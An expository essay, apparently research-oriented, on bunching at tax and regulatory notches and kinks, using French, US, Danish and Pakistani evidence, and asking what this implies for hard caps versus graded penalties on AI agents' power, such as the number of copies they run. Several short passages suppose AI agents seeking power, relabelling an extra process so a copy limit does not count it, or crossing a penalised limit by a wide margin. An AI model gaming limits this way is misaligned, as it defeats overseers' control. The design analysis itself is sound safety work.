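# Bunching at Notches and Kinks: What Tax and Regulatory Cutoffs Suggest About Limits on AI Power

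## What are notches and kinks, and why do they matter for limits on AI?

French labour law puts extra duties on a firm once it has 50 employees. Far more French firms declare 49 employees than 50 on their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) counted staff from payroll records instead in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, and the spike at 49 disappeared. This suggests that many firms had under-reported their workforce rather than kept it below 50.

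Economists call this clustering "bunching," and over the past fifteen years or so they have made it a standard way to measure how strongly people and firms respond to taxes and rules. How much bunching to expect depends on what changes at the cutoff.

In France, several obligations change at once when a firm reaches 50 employees. Under the current rules, listed in Service Public's *Works council (CSE)*, a firm with 49 employees has two elected staff delegates, who share 20 paid hours a month for that work. A firm with 50 has four delegates and 72 paid hours, and it must consult them on its strategy, its finances and any restructuring. The older rules that Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* also required a works council budget of at least 0.3% of total payroll, so hiring the fiftieth employee added a charge on the pay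 of the other 49 as well.

### Five kinds of schedule

A cutoff is any value of a measured quantity, such as income, headcount or floor space, at which the rules change. At a notch, the total cost jumps, so going one unit over adds a lump sum. At a kink, only the rate on further units changes. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, describes a kink as a break in the slope of the options open to a person and a notch as a break in their level.

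A hard limit is a cutoff that nobody may cross, so it amounts to a notch with an unlimited penalty. A graded penalty rises with the measured quantity, without any jumps.

An invented income tax makes the differences easier to see. The basic rate is 20%, and whatever happens, happens at an income of 50,000.

| Schedule | Tax at 49,900 | Tax at 50,000 | Tax at 50,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 20% on everything | 9,980 | 10,000 | 10,020 |
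| Kink: 40% on income above 50,000 | 9,980 | 10,000 | 10,040 |
| Notch: a charge of 2,000 for anyone above 50,000 | 9,980 | 10,000 | 12,020 |
| Smooth graded penalty: income squared, divided by 250,000 | 9,960 | 10,000 | 10,040 |
| Hard limit: no income above 50,000 | 9,980 | 10,000 | not allowed |

Somebody who earns 50,000 takes home 40,000 under each of these schedules. Suppose she could earn another 100. Under the flat tax she keeps 80 of it, and under the kink she keeps 60. Under the notch she pays 2,020 more in tax and ends up 1,920 poorer than if she had stopped at 50,000. She would have to earn 52,500 to take home 40,000 again. The stretch between 50,000 and 52,500 is a dominated region, a range just above a notch where a person works more and keeps less than at the cutoff.

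The kinked schedule is technically a graded penalty too, because its total never jumps, but it has a corner where the rate on the next unit of income changes suddenly. The smooth schedule has no corner because that rate climbs steadily, passing 40% at 50,000.

Real notches can be as crude as the invented one. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, gives the example of the US Saver's Credit, a tax credit for paying into a retirement account. A married couple with an income of $30,000 got back 50% of up to $2,000 in deposits, while a couple with $30,001 got back 20%, so one extra dollar of income could cost them $600. His other example is the municipal property tax in Jerusalem, which in 2010 charged 40.68 shekels per square metre in one zone for apartments of up to 120 square metres, and 54.70 for anything larger. The higher rate applied to the whole apartment, so crossing the line added 1,682.40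 shekels to the tax at once, and each further metre was taxed at the higher rate too. Many real notches combine a jump with a change of rate, as the French rules do.

### What counts as bunching

Bunching means that there are more agents (economists' word for the people or firms making choices) at or near a cutoff than there would be without it. Researchers can't observe the world without the cutoff, so they estimate what the spread of incomes or firm sizes would have been, which they call the counterfactual distribution. Garicano and colleagues had a fairly good guide for French firms, because large firms are rarer than small ones in a very regular way, which shows up as a straight line when both axes of the graph are logarithmic. That line breaks at 50 employees in France. There is no such break in the United States, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Why small isn't always beautiful*,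 a plain-language account of the same research.

Comparing the observed counts with the counterfactual gives the excess and missing mass. Suppose that without a notch at 50,000, 100 people would have earned between 49,000 and 50,000, and another 100 would have been in each band of 1,000 above that. With the notch, the tax office finds 180 people in the band just below the cutoff, then 50, 80 and 90 in the three bands above it, and 100 in each band after that. The excess mass is the surplus just below the cutoff, here 80 people. The missing mass is the shortage just above it, which is 50 plus 20 plus 10, also 80. The two match because everyone who left the upper bands in this made-up example moved to the band just below the cutoff. In real data they need not match, since some people may stop filing or stop working.

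Economists usually use this exercise to estimate an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the chosen quantity when what the agent keeps from each further unit changes by 1%. If a tax rate rises from 20% to 28%, a worker who used to keep 80 of each extra 100 she earned now keeps 72, which is 10% less. With an elasticity of 0.2, her pre-tax income falls by about 2%. The higher the elasticity, the more people change their behaviour when the reward changes.

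### Kinks cause bunching too

The theory predicts that people will bunch at both notches and kinks, but less at kinks.

A kink can cause a pile-up even though the total tax bill doesn't jump at the cutoff. Some people who would have earned somewhat more than 50,000 under the flat tax find extra work worthwhile if they keep 80 of each further 100, but not if they keep 60. Under the kinked schedule, these people all stop at exactly 50,000, even though one would otherwise have earned 50,400 and another 51,300.

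But the kink's pull is weak. Someone who overshoots it by 100 pays only 20 more than under the flat tax, while overshooting the notch by 100 costs an extra 2,000. A kink also leaves no gap above the line, because people who would have earned well over 50,000 cut back a little too and fill the space. A notch does leave a gap, and in the model in *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) it is wider than the dominated region, since some people would rather drop to the line than work much harder for slightly more money.

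(All of this is about kinks where the rate goes up. Where the rate on further units falls, people move away from the corner, and the result is a gap with no pile beside it.)

Bunching disappears when the tax schedule has no corner. Under the smooth schedule in the table, the rate on the next unit is 39.2% at an income of 49,000 and 40.8% at 51,000, so no particular income stands out as the place to stop. If people's earning capacities are spread smoothly, their incomes will be too, as Kleven and Waseem derive for any tax without notches or kinks. In the theory, everyone around 50,000 still works less, because they face roughly double the flat tax's rate on further income. This response leaves no bump on the graph, so a missing bump is poor evidence that a graded penalty had no effect.

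### From nuisance to method

According to a post on the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog, economists long treated bunching as a technical complication. They wanted to know how earnings respond to taxes, and thresholds made both the tax schedule and people's behaviour harder to model.

The change came with Saez (2010), *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, which had circulated as a draft since 1999. In his model, the amount of bunching at a kink is proportional to the elasticity, so economists can estimate the elasticity by measuring the bunching. In US tax returns, he found clear bunching only at the first kink, where the tax rate rose from 0 to 15%, and little or none at the others. The method still caught on, partly because it needs little data. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022), in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, point out that anonymous counts of tax returns at each income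 level are enough.

Economists were writing about notches by 1985 (*Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* cites Blinder and Rosen's work from that year), but Kleven and Waseem (2013) developed the technique for exploiting them in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*. They used tax records from Pakistan, where the income tax was a series of notches. Their paper addressed a weakness of kinks, which is that you can't tell from a small pile alone why it is small. It can mean that people barely care about the tax rate, or that they care but haven't noticed the rule, don't understand it, or can't easily change their hours. Economists call such obstacles optimization frictions.

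A notch also lets researchers measure the gap above it. Nobody with a free and informed choice should be in the dominated region, whatever their tastes, because they could have more money and more leisure by earning less. The number of people who are there anyway is therefore a direct measure of how strong the frictions are.

By 2016, when Kleven reviewed the field, researchers had applied the approach well beyond tax, to social security, welfare programmes, education, regulation and private companies' prices. Anagol and colleagues mention retirement incentives and mobile phone services among the later uses. Slemrod's examples of notches include some that don't involve government, such as charities that give donors a grander title above a certain sum.

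### The question about AI

An AI agent here means an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting on its own. It runs programs, spends money, sends messages and perhaps starts more copies of itself. Power means an agent's ability to bring about many different outcomes, through money, computing, access, copies of itself or influence over people. More of these resources would help with many tasks, so an agent could benefit from power even if nobody gave it power as a goal.

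Suppose developers want to limit an AI agent's power and have decided to measure it by counting the agent's copies. They could impose a hard limit of ten copies. Or they could use a graded penalty, where each further copy lowers the score the agent is trying to maximise, and the eleventh lowers it slightly more than the tenth. The bunching literature covers roughly this choice, with money in place of the score. It bears on how much power the agent ends up with under each design and how close to the edge it operates.

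The difference between a notch and a kink also affects how much an agent can gain from relabelling, which means changing how an activity is reported or classified without changing the activity itself. If the French payroll records are right, many firms did this at the 50-employee cutoff. An AI agent limited to ten copies would be doing the equivalent if it ran an eleventh process that did everything a copy does but that the rule didn't count as a copy.

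A first guess from the theory is that AI agents will crowd right up against a hard limit but won't crowd anywhere under a smooth penalty. This is only a guess, because the inference from taxpayers to AI agents could fail in several places.

Nearly all the evidence concerns notches that firms can cross at a finite cost, not hard limits. A French firm may employ 50 people if it accepts the duties that follow, and the most productive firms do. Microeconomic Insights remarks that Bill Gates would not have kept Microsoft tiny because of a labour law. A hard limit stops firms like Microsoft as well, and those are the cases where the most is at stake and the incentive to find a way round the limit is greatest. Data on firms that could pay and grow may understate that incentive.

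Bunching also depends on differences among many people, because a pile is visible only against a spread of incomes. Ten thousand agents running on the same model with the same instructions might all choose the same number of copies. To find anything like a counterfactual distribution, a researcher would probably have to vary the tasks, so that extra copies help a lot in some and hardly at all in others.

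The largest doubt is whether an AI agent weighs a penalty the way the theory requires. The taxpayer in the model compares what she keeps on either side of the cutoff. An AI agent might do the same, more carefully than any taxpayer. It might also have learned in training to avoid stated limits, and then it would stop well short of the cutoff regardless of the penalty. Or it might overlook the rule, as people do. Pakistani income records can't show which of these is true of a given system, so somebody has to test how AI agents respond to cutoffs.

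## How much bunching does theory predict at each kind of cutoff?

Suppose an income tax rate rises from 20% to 30% at an income of 100. If the higher rate applies only to income above 100, the standard model predicts that people who would otherwise have earned between 100 and about 103 will earn exactly 100. If the higher rate applies to the entire income of anyone who earns more than 100, the model predicts that people who would otherwise have earned up to about 140 will do the same. Both figures assume an elasticity of 0.25.

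### The model

The figures come from a model that Saez used for kinks and Kleven and Waseem extended to notches. Each person has an ability, n, which is the income she would choose if there were no tax. Her utility (economists' word for how well off she is by her own lights) is her take-home pay minus the cost of her effort:

utility = z − T(z) − n/(1 + 1/e) × (z/n)^(1 + 1/e)

Here z is her income before tax, T(z) is the tax on it and e is the elasticity. With e at 0.25, the effort cost is (n/5) × (z/n)^5. Because of the fifth power, this cost rises slowly at first and then very quickly as she approaches and passes her natural income.

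The model makes several simplifying assumptions. An extra unit of money is worth the same to a worker however much she already has (quasi-linear utility), so a lump-sum tax does not by itself change how much she works. People all have the same elasticity and differ only in ability, which varies smoothly across the population, with no natural clump at 100.

She keeps earning until the next unit of income costs her as much in effort as it brings in. The effort cost of that unit is (z/n)^(1/e), and she keeps 1 − t of it, where t is the tax rate on the next unit. Setting the two equal gives

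z = n × (1 − t)^e

At a tax rate of 20%, 0.8^0.25 is 0.946, so people earn about 5% less than they would without tax. The same equation, turned round, shows which ability leads to a given income:

n = z / (1 − t)^e

Only one level of ability leads to a given income, unless the tax rate on the next unit of income jumps there, in which case people with a range of abilities all end up at that income.

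### Who stops at a kink

Call the cutoff K, and let the rate jump there from t₀ to t₁. Everyone with an ability between K/(1 − t₀)^e and K/(1 − t₁)^e now chooses exactly K. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2022), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, call this range the bunching interval. The person at the bottom of it would have earned K anyway. The person at the top is the marginal buncher, the one furthest above the cutoff who still chooses to move down to it. If the old rate had applied throughout, she would have earned

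K × ((1 − t₀)/(1 − t₁))^e

This is Saez's kink formula. For the example, the formula gives 100 × (0.8/0.7)^0.25, or 103.4. Someone who would have earned 102 therefore stops at 100. Someone who would have earned 110 cuts back only to 106.4, because she too keeps less of each unit above 100.

Only the ratio between the shares of an extra dollar that a person keeps below and above the kink matters here, not the tax rates themselves. Saez points out that a rise from 0 to 10% should have the same effect as a rise from 90% to 91%, since both cut the share kept by a tenth.

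To turn the interval into a head count, multiply its width by the number of people who would have been at each income. If there would have been 10 people per unit of income, the kink gathers about 34 of them. (This treats the counterfactual distribution as flat across the interval, which is harmless when the interval is this narrow.)

### Who stops at a notch

If the 30% rate instead applies to all of a person's income once she earns more than 100, she takes home 80 when she earns 100 but only 70.70 when she earns 101. She doesn't get back to 80 until she earns 80/0.7, or 114.3, so the dominated region runs from 100 to about 114.

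Even people who would otherwise earn well beyond that point reduce their earnings to the cutoff, because the extra money has to make up for the extra effort. For example, someone earning 120 would take home only 4 more than at the cutoff.

Finding the marginal buncher means comparing the best she can do on each side. If she stops at the line, her utility is

80 − (n/5) × (100/n)^5

If she crosses, she pays 30% on everything, and the best income for her is n × 0.7^0.25. Putting that into the utility formula gives

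0.8 × n × 0.7^1.25

The marginal buncher is the person for whom these two are equal. Trial and error gives her an ability of about 148.1, so she would have earned 140 under the flat 20% tax.

At the line, she takes home 80 and her effort costs 4.2, which leaves 75.8. Her best income above the line is 135.4, where she takes home 94.8 and her effort costs 19.0, which also leaves 75.8. A less able person, who would have earned 130 under the flat tax, is left with 74.4 at the line and at most 70.4 above it, so she stays at the line. A more able person, who would have earned 150, is left with 76.8 at the line and 81.2 above it, so she crosses it.

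Kleven and Waseem give the general version. Let r be the cutoff divided by the income the marginal buncher would have had without the notch. Then

r − r^(1 + 1/e)/(1 + 1/e) − ((1 − t₁)/(1 − t₀))^(1 + e)/(1 + e) = 0

In the example r is 0.714, and 100/0.714 is 140 again.

So the people who bunch at the notch come from a stretch 40 units wide, compared with 3.4 for the kink. At 10 people per unit of income, that is 400 people compared with 34. Assuming a flat distribution is riskier over a stretch this wide, and if incomes thin out towards the top, the true number is below 400. The notch also leaves a gap between 100 and 135.4, where nobody chooses to earn. The marginal buncher is indifferent between those two incomes, everyone less able stays at or below 100, and everyone more able earns more than 135.4.

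Most of this comes from the jump in total tax rather than the higher rate on further income. Even with the rate left at 20%, a fixed charge of 10 for crossing the cutoff would lead people who would otherwise earn up to 132.5 to stay at the cutoff.

The elasticity matters too, but less than one might expect:

| Elasticity | Kink draws people from up to | Notch draws people from up to | Hole ends at |
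|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 114.3 | 114.3 |
| 0.1 | 101.3 | 126.3 | 124.6 |
| 0.25 | 103.4 | 140.0 | 135.4 |
| 0.5 | 106.9 | 159.1 | 148.9 |

The top row is the strangest. A person with zero elasticity earns the same whatever share of the next unit she keeps, so she ignores a kink completely. But if she was going to earn 110, the notch leaves her with 77, and she can have 80 by earning less, so she moves to the line. Kleven and Waseem regard this as a fundamental difference between notches and kinks. It means that a big pile below a notch is no proof that people are sensitive to tax rates. (Working back from a pile to an elasticity is hard in general, and Bertanha and colleagues prove that at a kink it can't be done without assumptions about how abilities are distributed.)

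### Who stops at a hard limit or under a smooth penalty

With a hard limit at 100, nobody can choose to go over, so everyone who would have earned more stops at the line, whether she would have earned 101 or 1,000. The pile therefore contains the whole upper part of the distribution. Some of the most able might give up work altogether, a response that Kleven and Waseem allow for at very large notches, but nobody in the model has a reason to stop short of 100 if she would have earned more.

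Under a smooth penalty, nobody bunches, because only one level of ability leads to each income. In the smooth schedule from the earlier table, scaled down so that the cutoff is at 100, the tax is income squared divided by 500, or 20 at an income of 100. People who would have earned 90, 100, 110 and 120 under the flat tax now earn 85.7, 94.0, 102.0 and 109.8. They all earn less, and their incomes are about 8 apart instead of 10.

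The next table puts the four schedules side by side, for people with an elasticity of 0.25.

| Income under flat 20% tax | With kink | With notch | With hard limit | With smooth penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 85.7 |
| 102 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.6 |
| 110 | 106.4 | 100 | 100 | 102.0 |
| 130 | 125.7 | 100 | 100 | 117.3 |
| 150 | 145.1 | 145.1 | 100 | 131.6 |
| 200 | 193.4 | 193.4 | 100 | 162.6 |

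The smooth penalty cuts high incomes more than the kink or the notch does, because its rate on the next unit is already 40% at 100 and keeps rising. A gentler smooth penalty would cut them less. The smooth penalty also reduces the income of the person at 90, which the three schedules with a cutoff leave unchanged.

### When a steep kink works like a hard limit

The kink in the table looks much weaker than a hard limit, partly because the example uses a small kink. For a single agent whose preferences the designer knows, a steep enough kink leads to the same choice as a hard limit.

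To see why, suppose a hard limit holds the marginal buncher from the notch example at 100, when she would otherwise have earned 140. If the limit rose by one unit, she would take home another 0.80 and put in extra effort worth about 0.21, so she would gain 0.59. Economists call this gain the shadow price of the limit, or its Lagrange multiplier. Now suppose an extra charge of 0.60 for each unit above 100 replaces the limit. The charge is more than she would gain from the first unit above 100, and she would gain even less from later units, so she stops at exactly 100.

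To hold everyone whom the 30% notch holds, a kink needs a tax rate of about 79% above the line, which is the original 20% plus the shadow price. Saez's formula gives the same answer, since (0.8/0.208)^0.25 is 1.40.

Mathematicians call a penalty exact if it gives the same solution as the constraint it replaces. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* illustrates this with the problem of making x as small as possible, but no smaller than 1. If the penalty per unit of shortfall is more than 1, the best choice is x = 1, but if it is less than 1, the best choice is to ignore the limit and keep lowering x. In general, once the slope of the penalty is above the largest Lagrange multiplier, the solution of the constrained problem is at least a local optimum of the penalised one, meaning that no small step away from it helps. For convex problems (in economic terms, those where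 each further unit is worth no more than the last), *Sufficiency of Exact Penalty Minimization* (Mangasarian, 1983) showed that a single penalty above some threshold is enough to solve the whole problem.

AI researchers use the same result in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by giving it numerical rewards for its actions. To keep a system's costs below a limit during training, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, replaced the limit in each training step with a kinked penalty, which is zero up to a threshold and rises in a straight line after it. They proved that the two versions have the same solutions if the penalty's slope is at least as large as the multiplier.

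Without the corner, the woman who would have earned 140 would not stop exactly at the line. Suppose her penalty is instead 0.05 times the square of the amount she earns over 100, on top of the 20% tax. The penalty for going slightly over the line is almost zero, so she goes over and ends up at 105.4. If the penalty is ten times as large, she stops at 100.6, and if it is a hundred times as large, at 100.06. Raising the penalty brings her closer to the line but never exactly to it. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning under safety constraints, gives the general rule that a smooth penalty starting at the limit typically matches the constraint only as its coefficient goes to infinity.

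A designer who knows the agent doesn't need a corner if the charge applies from the first unit. A flat tax of 79.2% on all income would also lead this woman to earn 100. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves more generally that in convex problems, a constant price equal to the multiplier reproduces the constrained solution. *Price vs Quantity*, a set of lecture slides by Bourany (2023), presents the same equivalence for a regulator who can either order a quantity of a good or set its price.

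But a flat tax works only at the right rate, while a kink works at any rate that is high enough. If the tax office sets the rate at 90% to be safe, the woman drops to 83 under a flat tax but stays at 100 under a kink that starts there.

### Where the equivalence fails

The analysis so far assumes one agent with known preferences who optimises perfectly. If any of these assumptions fails, the choice between a kink and a hard limit starts to matter.

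Each agent has a different shadow price, so a kink that holds one at the cutoff may not hold another. Holding someone at 100 takes a top rate of 45% if she would have earned 110, 79% if she would have earned 140 and 95% if she would have earned 200. If the rate is set at 45% to hold the first person, the third would still earn 182. A hard limit holds all three at 100, and the designer doesn't need to know what each would have earned. In this model a tax rate of 100% would do the same, because nobody would work to earn more if all the extra income were taxed away. But this depends on the benefit being taxable income. If the designer can't take away what the agent gains from going over the cutoff, there may be no obvious rate that is high enough for everyone.

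The designer's ignorance about even a single agent causes a similar problem. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (Pizer 1997) describes it for pollution, where a tax fixes the cost of the last unit of compliance but leaves the amount of compliance uncertain, and a quota does the reverse. In the tax example, a kink of 79% chosen for someone expected to earn 140 without it holds her at 100 if she would really have earned 120, but lets her go to 107 if she would have earned 150. A hard limit would hold her at 100 in both cases, even if going further were worth a great deal to her.

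The result also weakens when each further unit is worth more than the last. In the tax model each is worth less, so an agent who won't go slightly over the line won't go far over it either. Ramirez and colleagues give a simple example where that fails. Restated without trigonometry, an agent can use any amount q of a resource from 0 to 1, and gains 1 − √(1 − q²) from it. The first half of the resource is worth 0.13 to the agent and the second half 0.87. The designer wants q at or below some limit, say 0.5.

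No constant price per unit leads the agent to choose 0.5, because it takes everything at any price below 1 and nothing at any price above 1. A kinked penalty that applies only above 0.5 can work, but it must be much steeper than the shadow price at the limit, which is 0.58. A penalty slightly steeper than that deters a small step over the limit, but the agent would still go all the way to 1, because the second half is worth 0.87 and the penalty on it would be only about 0.29. To keep the agent at 0.5, the slope has to be above 1.73, three times the shadow price. A hard limit at 0.5 keeps it there without a penalty.

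A kink could fail completely if the gains from exceeding the cutoff accelerate. In the textbook chapter's example, the benefit grows with the square of a variable that has no upper bound. A penalty that rises in a straight line fails here at any slope, because the benefit always exceeds the penalty once the excess is large enough.

It is an open question whether an AI agent's gains from power look more like the taxpayer's or more like this, and the answer probably depends on the task. If a job needs 50 copies of the agent to work at all, the eleventh copy adds nothing alone, but the eleventh to fiftieth together add a lot, so the gains accelerate over at least part of the range. A steep kink is therefore as good as a hard limit for AI agents only if returns diminish, or if the designer sets the slope by the largest possible gain rather than the gain from the next unit.

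Saez worked out that when people can aim at an income but can't hit it exactly, the spike at a kink becomes a hump around it. Someone aiming for 100 might end up at 97 or 103, so the rate she expects to pay on further effort is an average of the rates on both sides. For her, the corner is in effect a smooth curve. By the same reasoning, someone who faces a severe penalty for crossing a line and can't control her income precisely should aim some way below it.

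Two designs with the same theoretical solution may produce AI systems that behave differently, because training introduces errors of its own. According to *CSPO*, the large penalty coefficients that designers often need to enforce a limit can make training noisier and behaviour overly conservative. Milosevic and colleagues warn that a system that reaches the limit too early in training, or repeatedly crosses it, may settle on behaviour that respects the limit but earns little reward.

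### Those who cross a notch go well past it

In the tax example, the least able people who cross the cutoff earn just over 100 under the kink, but 135 under the notch. This difference matters for anyone who wants to use a fixed penalty to keep agents near a limit.

This is because a fixed charge deters people only at the moment of crossing. Once someone has paid it, the next unit costs no more than it would have without the cutoff, so she goes as far as she would have anyway. Suppose the tax rate stays at 20% and the only penalty is a fixed charge for earning more than 100. With a charge of 10, nobody earns between 100 and 132.5. The gap extends to 151.5 with a charge of 20, and to 185 with a charge of 40. A larger charge keeps more people at the cutoff, but it also increases the size of the smallest breach that anyone still finds worthwhile.

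In a real population the edge of the hole would be blurred. As Kleven and Waseem point out, elasticities differ from person to person, and people with low elasticities reappear first. In the 30% notch example, people with an elasticity of zero would reappear starting at 114, those with 0.1 at 125 and those with 0.5 only at 149. Even without frictions such as inattention, the observed count would climb gradually from the end of the dominated region.

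By the same reasoning, a fixed penalty for exceeding a limit should produce many AI agents at the limit, few slightly above it and some far above it, but only if the agents weigh the penalty against the gain, as the taxpayer does. In that case, the absence of small breaches would be weak evidence that a large one won't happen, and a small breach would more likely be a mistake than a calculated choice.

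A designer who expects some agents to cross the line can add a charge that keeps rising beyond it. The 30% notch has a small effect of this kind because people who cross it also keep less of each further unit they earn, so the marginal buncher's best income above the line is 135, not the 140 she would have earned under the flat tax. With a much steeper rate above the line, those who cross would stay closer to it, and fewer people would find crossing worthwhile.

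## How differently do taxpayers behave at kinks and at notches?

Wage earners bunch only slightly at kinks, even large ones, whereas taxpayers in Pakistan bunch below every notch in their income tax. Both findings fit the theory, but self-employed people and companies sometimes bunch sharply at kinks, and Dutch recipients of cash benefits bunch at neither kinks nor notches.

### Kinks in the United States and Denmark

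Saez began with samples of US tax returns from 1979 to 1994, averaging a little over 100,000 a year. After the 1986 tax reform, the schedule had two main kinks, where the rate rose from 0 to 15% and then from 15% to 28%. In his model, taxpayers should bunch about equally at the two, because each cuts what they keep of the next dollar by about 15%. But he saw bunching only at the first, even in 1994, when taxpayers had had about seven years to get used to the second.

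People start to owe income tax at the first kink, which may make it easier to notice. Even there, Saez found a hump rather than a spike, so few people were hitting the cutoff exactly. The hump grew between 1988 and 1994, and it was larger among people who itemised their deductions and so had more ways to adjust their taxable income. Missing returns could also have produced the hump, if many people below the cutoff didn't file. But the hump remained when Saez looked only at people who expected a refund, since they had a reason to file whatever their income.

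Saez's published 2010 article also covers the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US subsidy for low-paid workers. The credit grows with earnings until a certain income, where it stops growing and creates a kink. Saez found clear bunching there, but only among the self-employed, and a simple model of tax evasion could account for it. Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2012) later used the amount of this bunching in an area to measure how well people there knew the rules, in *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods to Uncover the Impacts*.

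Denmark had a larger kink, and its records cover almost everyone. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011), in *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*, used tax records from 1994 to 2001, with 17.9 million yearly observations of wage earners. In 2000, the marginal tax rate started at about 45%, rose at 164,300 kroner (the middle kink), and rose again to about 63% at 267,600 kroner, or roughly $45,000 (the top kink). The amount people kept of each additional krone fell by 11% at the middle kink and by 30% at the top kink.

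Taxpayers bunched visibly at the top kink. The excess number of people there equalled 81% of those who would otherwise have been in a band 1,000 kroner wide, as if everyone who would have earned up to 810 kroner above the cutoff had earned exactly the cutoff amount instead. With the elasticity of 0.25 used in the earlier examples, the kink would have drawn people from up to about 25,000 kroner above. The actual bunching implies an elasticity of only about 0.01.

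The middle kink had almost no effect. The excess mass there was 6% of a band, whereas the elasticity implied by the top kink would have produced 16%. The difference in size between the two kinks therefore explains only part of the drop in bunching.

One possible reason is that people with higher incomes respond more to taxes. To test this, Chetty and colleagues followed people whose income was near the top kink in one year and near the middle kink two years later. These people bunched at the top kink, where the excess mass was 54% of a band, but hardly at all at the middle one, where it was 6%. The hump also followed the top cutoff from year to year, even when inflation and average wages would have moved it elsewhere.

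The response varied a lot by occupation. Among schoolteachers, the excess mass at the top kink was 354% of a band, while military personnel didn't bunch at all.

Some of the bunching wasn't the workers' own choice. Some workers had deductions or other income, so they reached the top rate at a different wage from most of their colleagues. They still bunched at the usual cutoff, where their own tax rate didn't change. Chetty and colleagues conclude that employers and unions design jobs around the tax position of the majority.

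### Who bunches at kinks

Self-employed Danes bunched sharply at both kinks, including the middle one that wage earners ignored. Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026) also find clear bunching at a kink among self-employed Norwegians, but they estimate small elasticities.

Companies can respond strongly to kinks as well. Waseem (2013), in *Essays on Taxation in Limited Tax Capacity Environment*, describes a Pakistani tax he studied with four colleagues. Many companies owed 35% of their profits or 0.5% of their turnover, whichever was more. The two amounts were equal when profits were 1.43% of turnover. A company could save tax by overstating its costs, but only until its reported profits fell to that level, because below it the tax depended on turnover alone.

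Companies bunched around 1.43%. When the government suspended the turnover tax in 2008, the bunching disappeared. By 2010 the tax was back at double the rate, which moved the kink to 2.86%, and companies bunched there instead.

This was a kink, since the total tax didn't jump anywhere, yet many taxpayers bunched at it. Companies and self-employed people report their own figures, so they can probably hit a target more easily than an employee whose wage the employer reports.

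### Pakistan's notches

In 2006, Pakistan's income tax had 13 notches for the self-employed and 20 for wage earners. At each one, a higher rate applied to all of a person's income. At an income of 500,000 rupees (then about $8,000), earning one more rupee raised a self-employed person's tax by 12,500 rupees and a wage earner's by 5,000, according to Waseem.

Kleven and Waseem had every personal income tax return filed in Pakistan, about a million a year. The filers weren't typical of the population. Only about 2% of working-age people were on the tax register, and more than 99% of filers were men.

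Every notch was at a round number, which complicated the analysis because nearly 60% of the self-employed reported their income in whole thousands, even where there was no notch. Kleven and Waseem therefore looked separately at people who didn't report round figures. For the full population, they compared each notch with similarly round incomes that had no notch.

In the data, taxpayers bunched sharply below every notch, and there were fewer than expected just above it. Larger notches drew more people. The group just below 300,000 rupees, where the tax rate rose by 2.5 percentage points, was bigger than the one just below 200,000, where it rose by 1 point. Wage earners bunched less than the self-employed, although wage earners also faced smaller notches. Most people whose incomes fell in the dominated regions did not move out of them.

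The next table gives the 2012 estimates for people who didn't report round figures, with amounts in rupees. A notch's reach is how far above it the marginal buncher would otherwise have been, corrected for people who don't respond. The last column shows how far a kink would have reached, calculated with Saez's formula from the same elasticities and tax rates.

| Group and notch | Rise in rate (points) | Dominated region | Reach of the notch | Elasticity | Reach of a kink with the same rates |
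|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, 300,000 | 2.5 | 8,108 | 26,700 | 0.101 | 800 |
| Self-employed, 400,000 | 2.5 | 11,111 | 35,300 | 0.095 | 1,000 |
| Self-employed, 500,000 | 2.5 | 14,286 | 22,600 | 0.017 | 240 |
| Self-employed, 600,000 | 2.5 | 17,647 | 27,400 | 0.016 | 280 |
| Wage earners, 500,000 | 1.0 | 5,236 | 11,300 | 0.016 | 80 |
| Wage earners, 600,000 | 1.5 | 9,574 | 26,900 | 0.044 | 420 |
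| Wage earners, 700,000 | 1.5 | 11,351 | 12,400 | 0.002 | 20 |
| Wage earners, 850,000 | 1.5 | 14,011 | 20,700 | 0.008 | 110 |

At 300,000 rupees, the tax rate on all income rose from 5% to 7.5%, and people moved down to this notch from as much as 26,700 rupees above it. If the higher rate had applied only to income above 300,000 rupees, people with the same elasticity would have moved down from at most about 800 rupees above.

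These elasticities are the lower of two estimates. The higher estimates for the self-employed range from about 0.15 to 0.29 at these four notches. With those estimates, each notch still reaches roughly 20 to 25 times as far as the kink would.

The 700,000-rupee notch comes close to the theory's case of zero elasticity, since its reach is barely longer than the dominated region.

Waseem's thesis contains a later version of the analysis, with an extra year of data for the self-employed. The figures differ somewhat, but the pattern is the same. The self-employed moved by 5–15% of their earnings at the notches, and most of their elasticities were between 0.05 and 0.25. Wage earners mostly moved by 2–5%, with elasticities around 0.05 or lower.

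Another notch depended on the source of a person's income. Anyone who got at least half of it from self-employment paid the higher self-employed rates on all of it, which were about 6 percentage points higher on average. People also bunched on the lower-tax side of this line, but less precisely, and some went well past it.

Taxpayers also bunched at exactly 50%, which was on the higher-tax side of the cutoff. Kleven and Waseem suggest that these people may have reported equal amounts of both kinds of income because they didn't know the true split, or may have aimed for the cutoff without realising that, unlike every other cutoff in the system, it belonged to the higher-tax side.

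### When Pakistan replaced notches with kinks

A 2008 change to Pakistan's tax on wage earners allows a nearly direct comparison of notches and kinks. The government kept the notched schedule but let taxpayers choose an alternative calculation above each cutoff. Under the alternative, the total tax didn't jump at the cutoff, but taxpayers paid a steep rate on income above it, from 20% at the lower cutoffs to 60% at the highest.

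For example, suppose the tax rate on all income rises from 5% to 6% at a notch of 600,000 rupees. Someone who earns 610,000 owes 36,600 under the notched schedule. If the alternative charges 5% on the first 600,000 and 40% on the excess, he owes 30,000 plus 4,000, or 34,000, so he chooses the alternative. If he earns more than about 617,600 rupees, he owes less under the notched schedule and chooses that instead.

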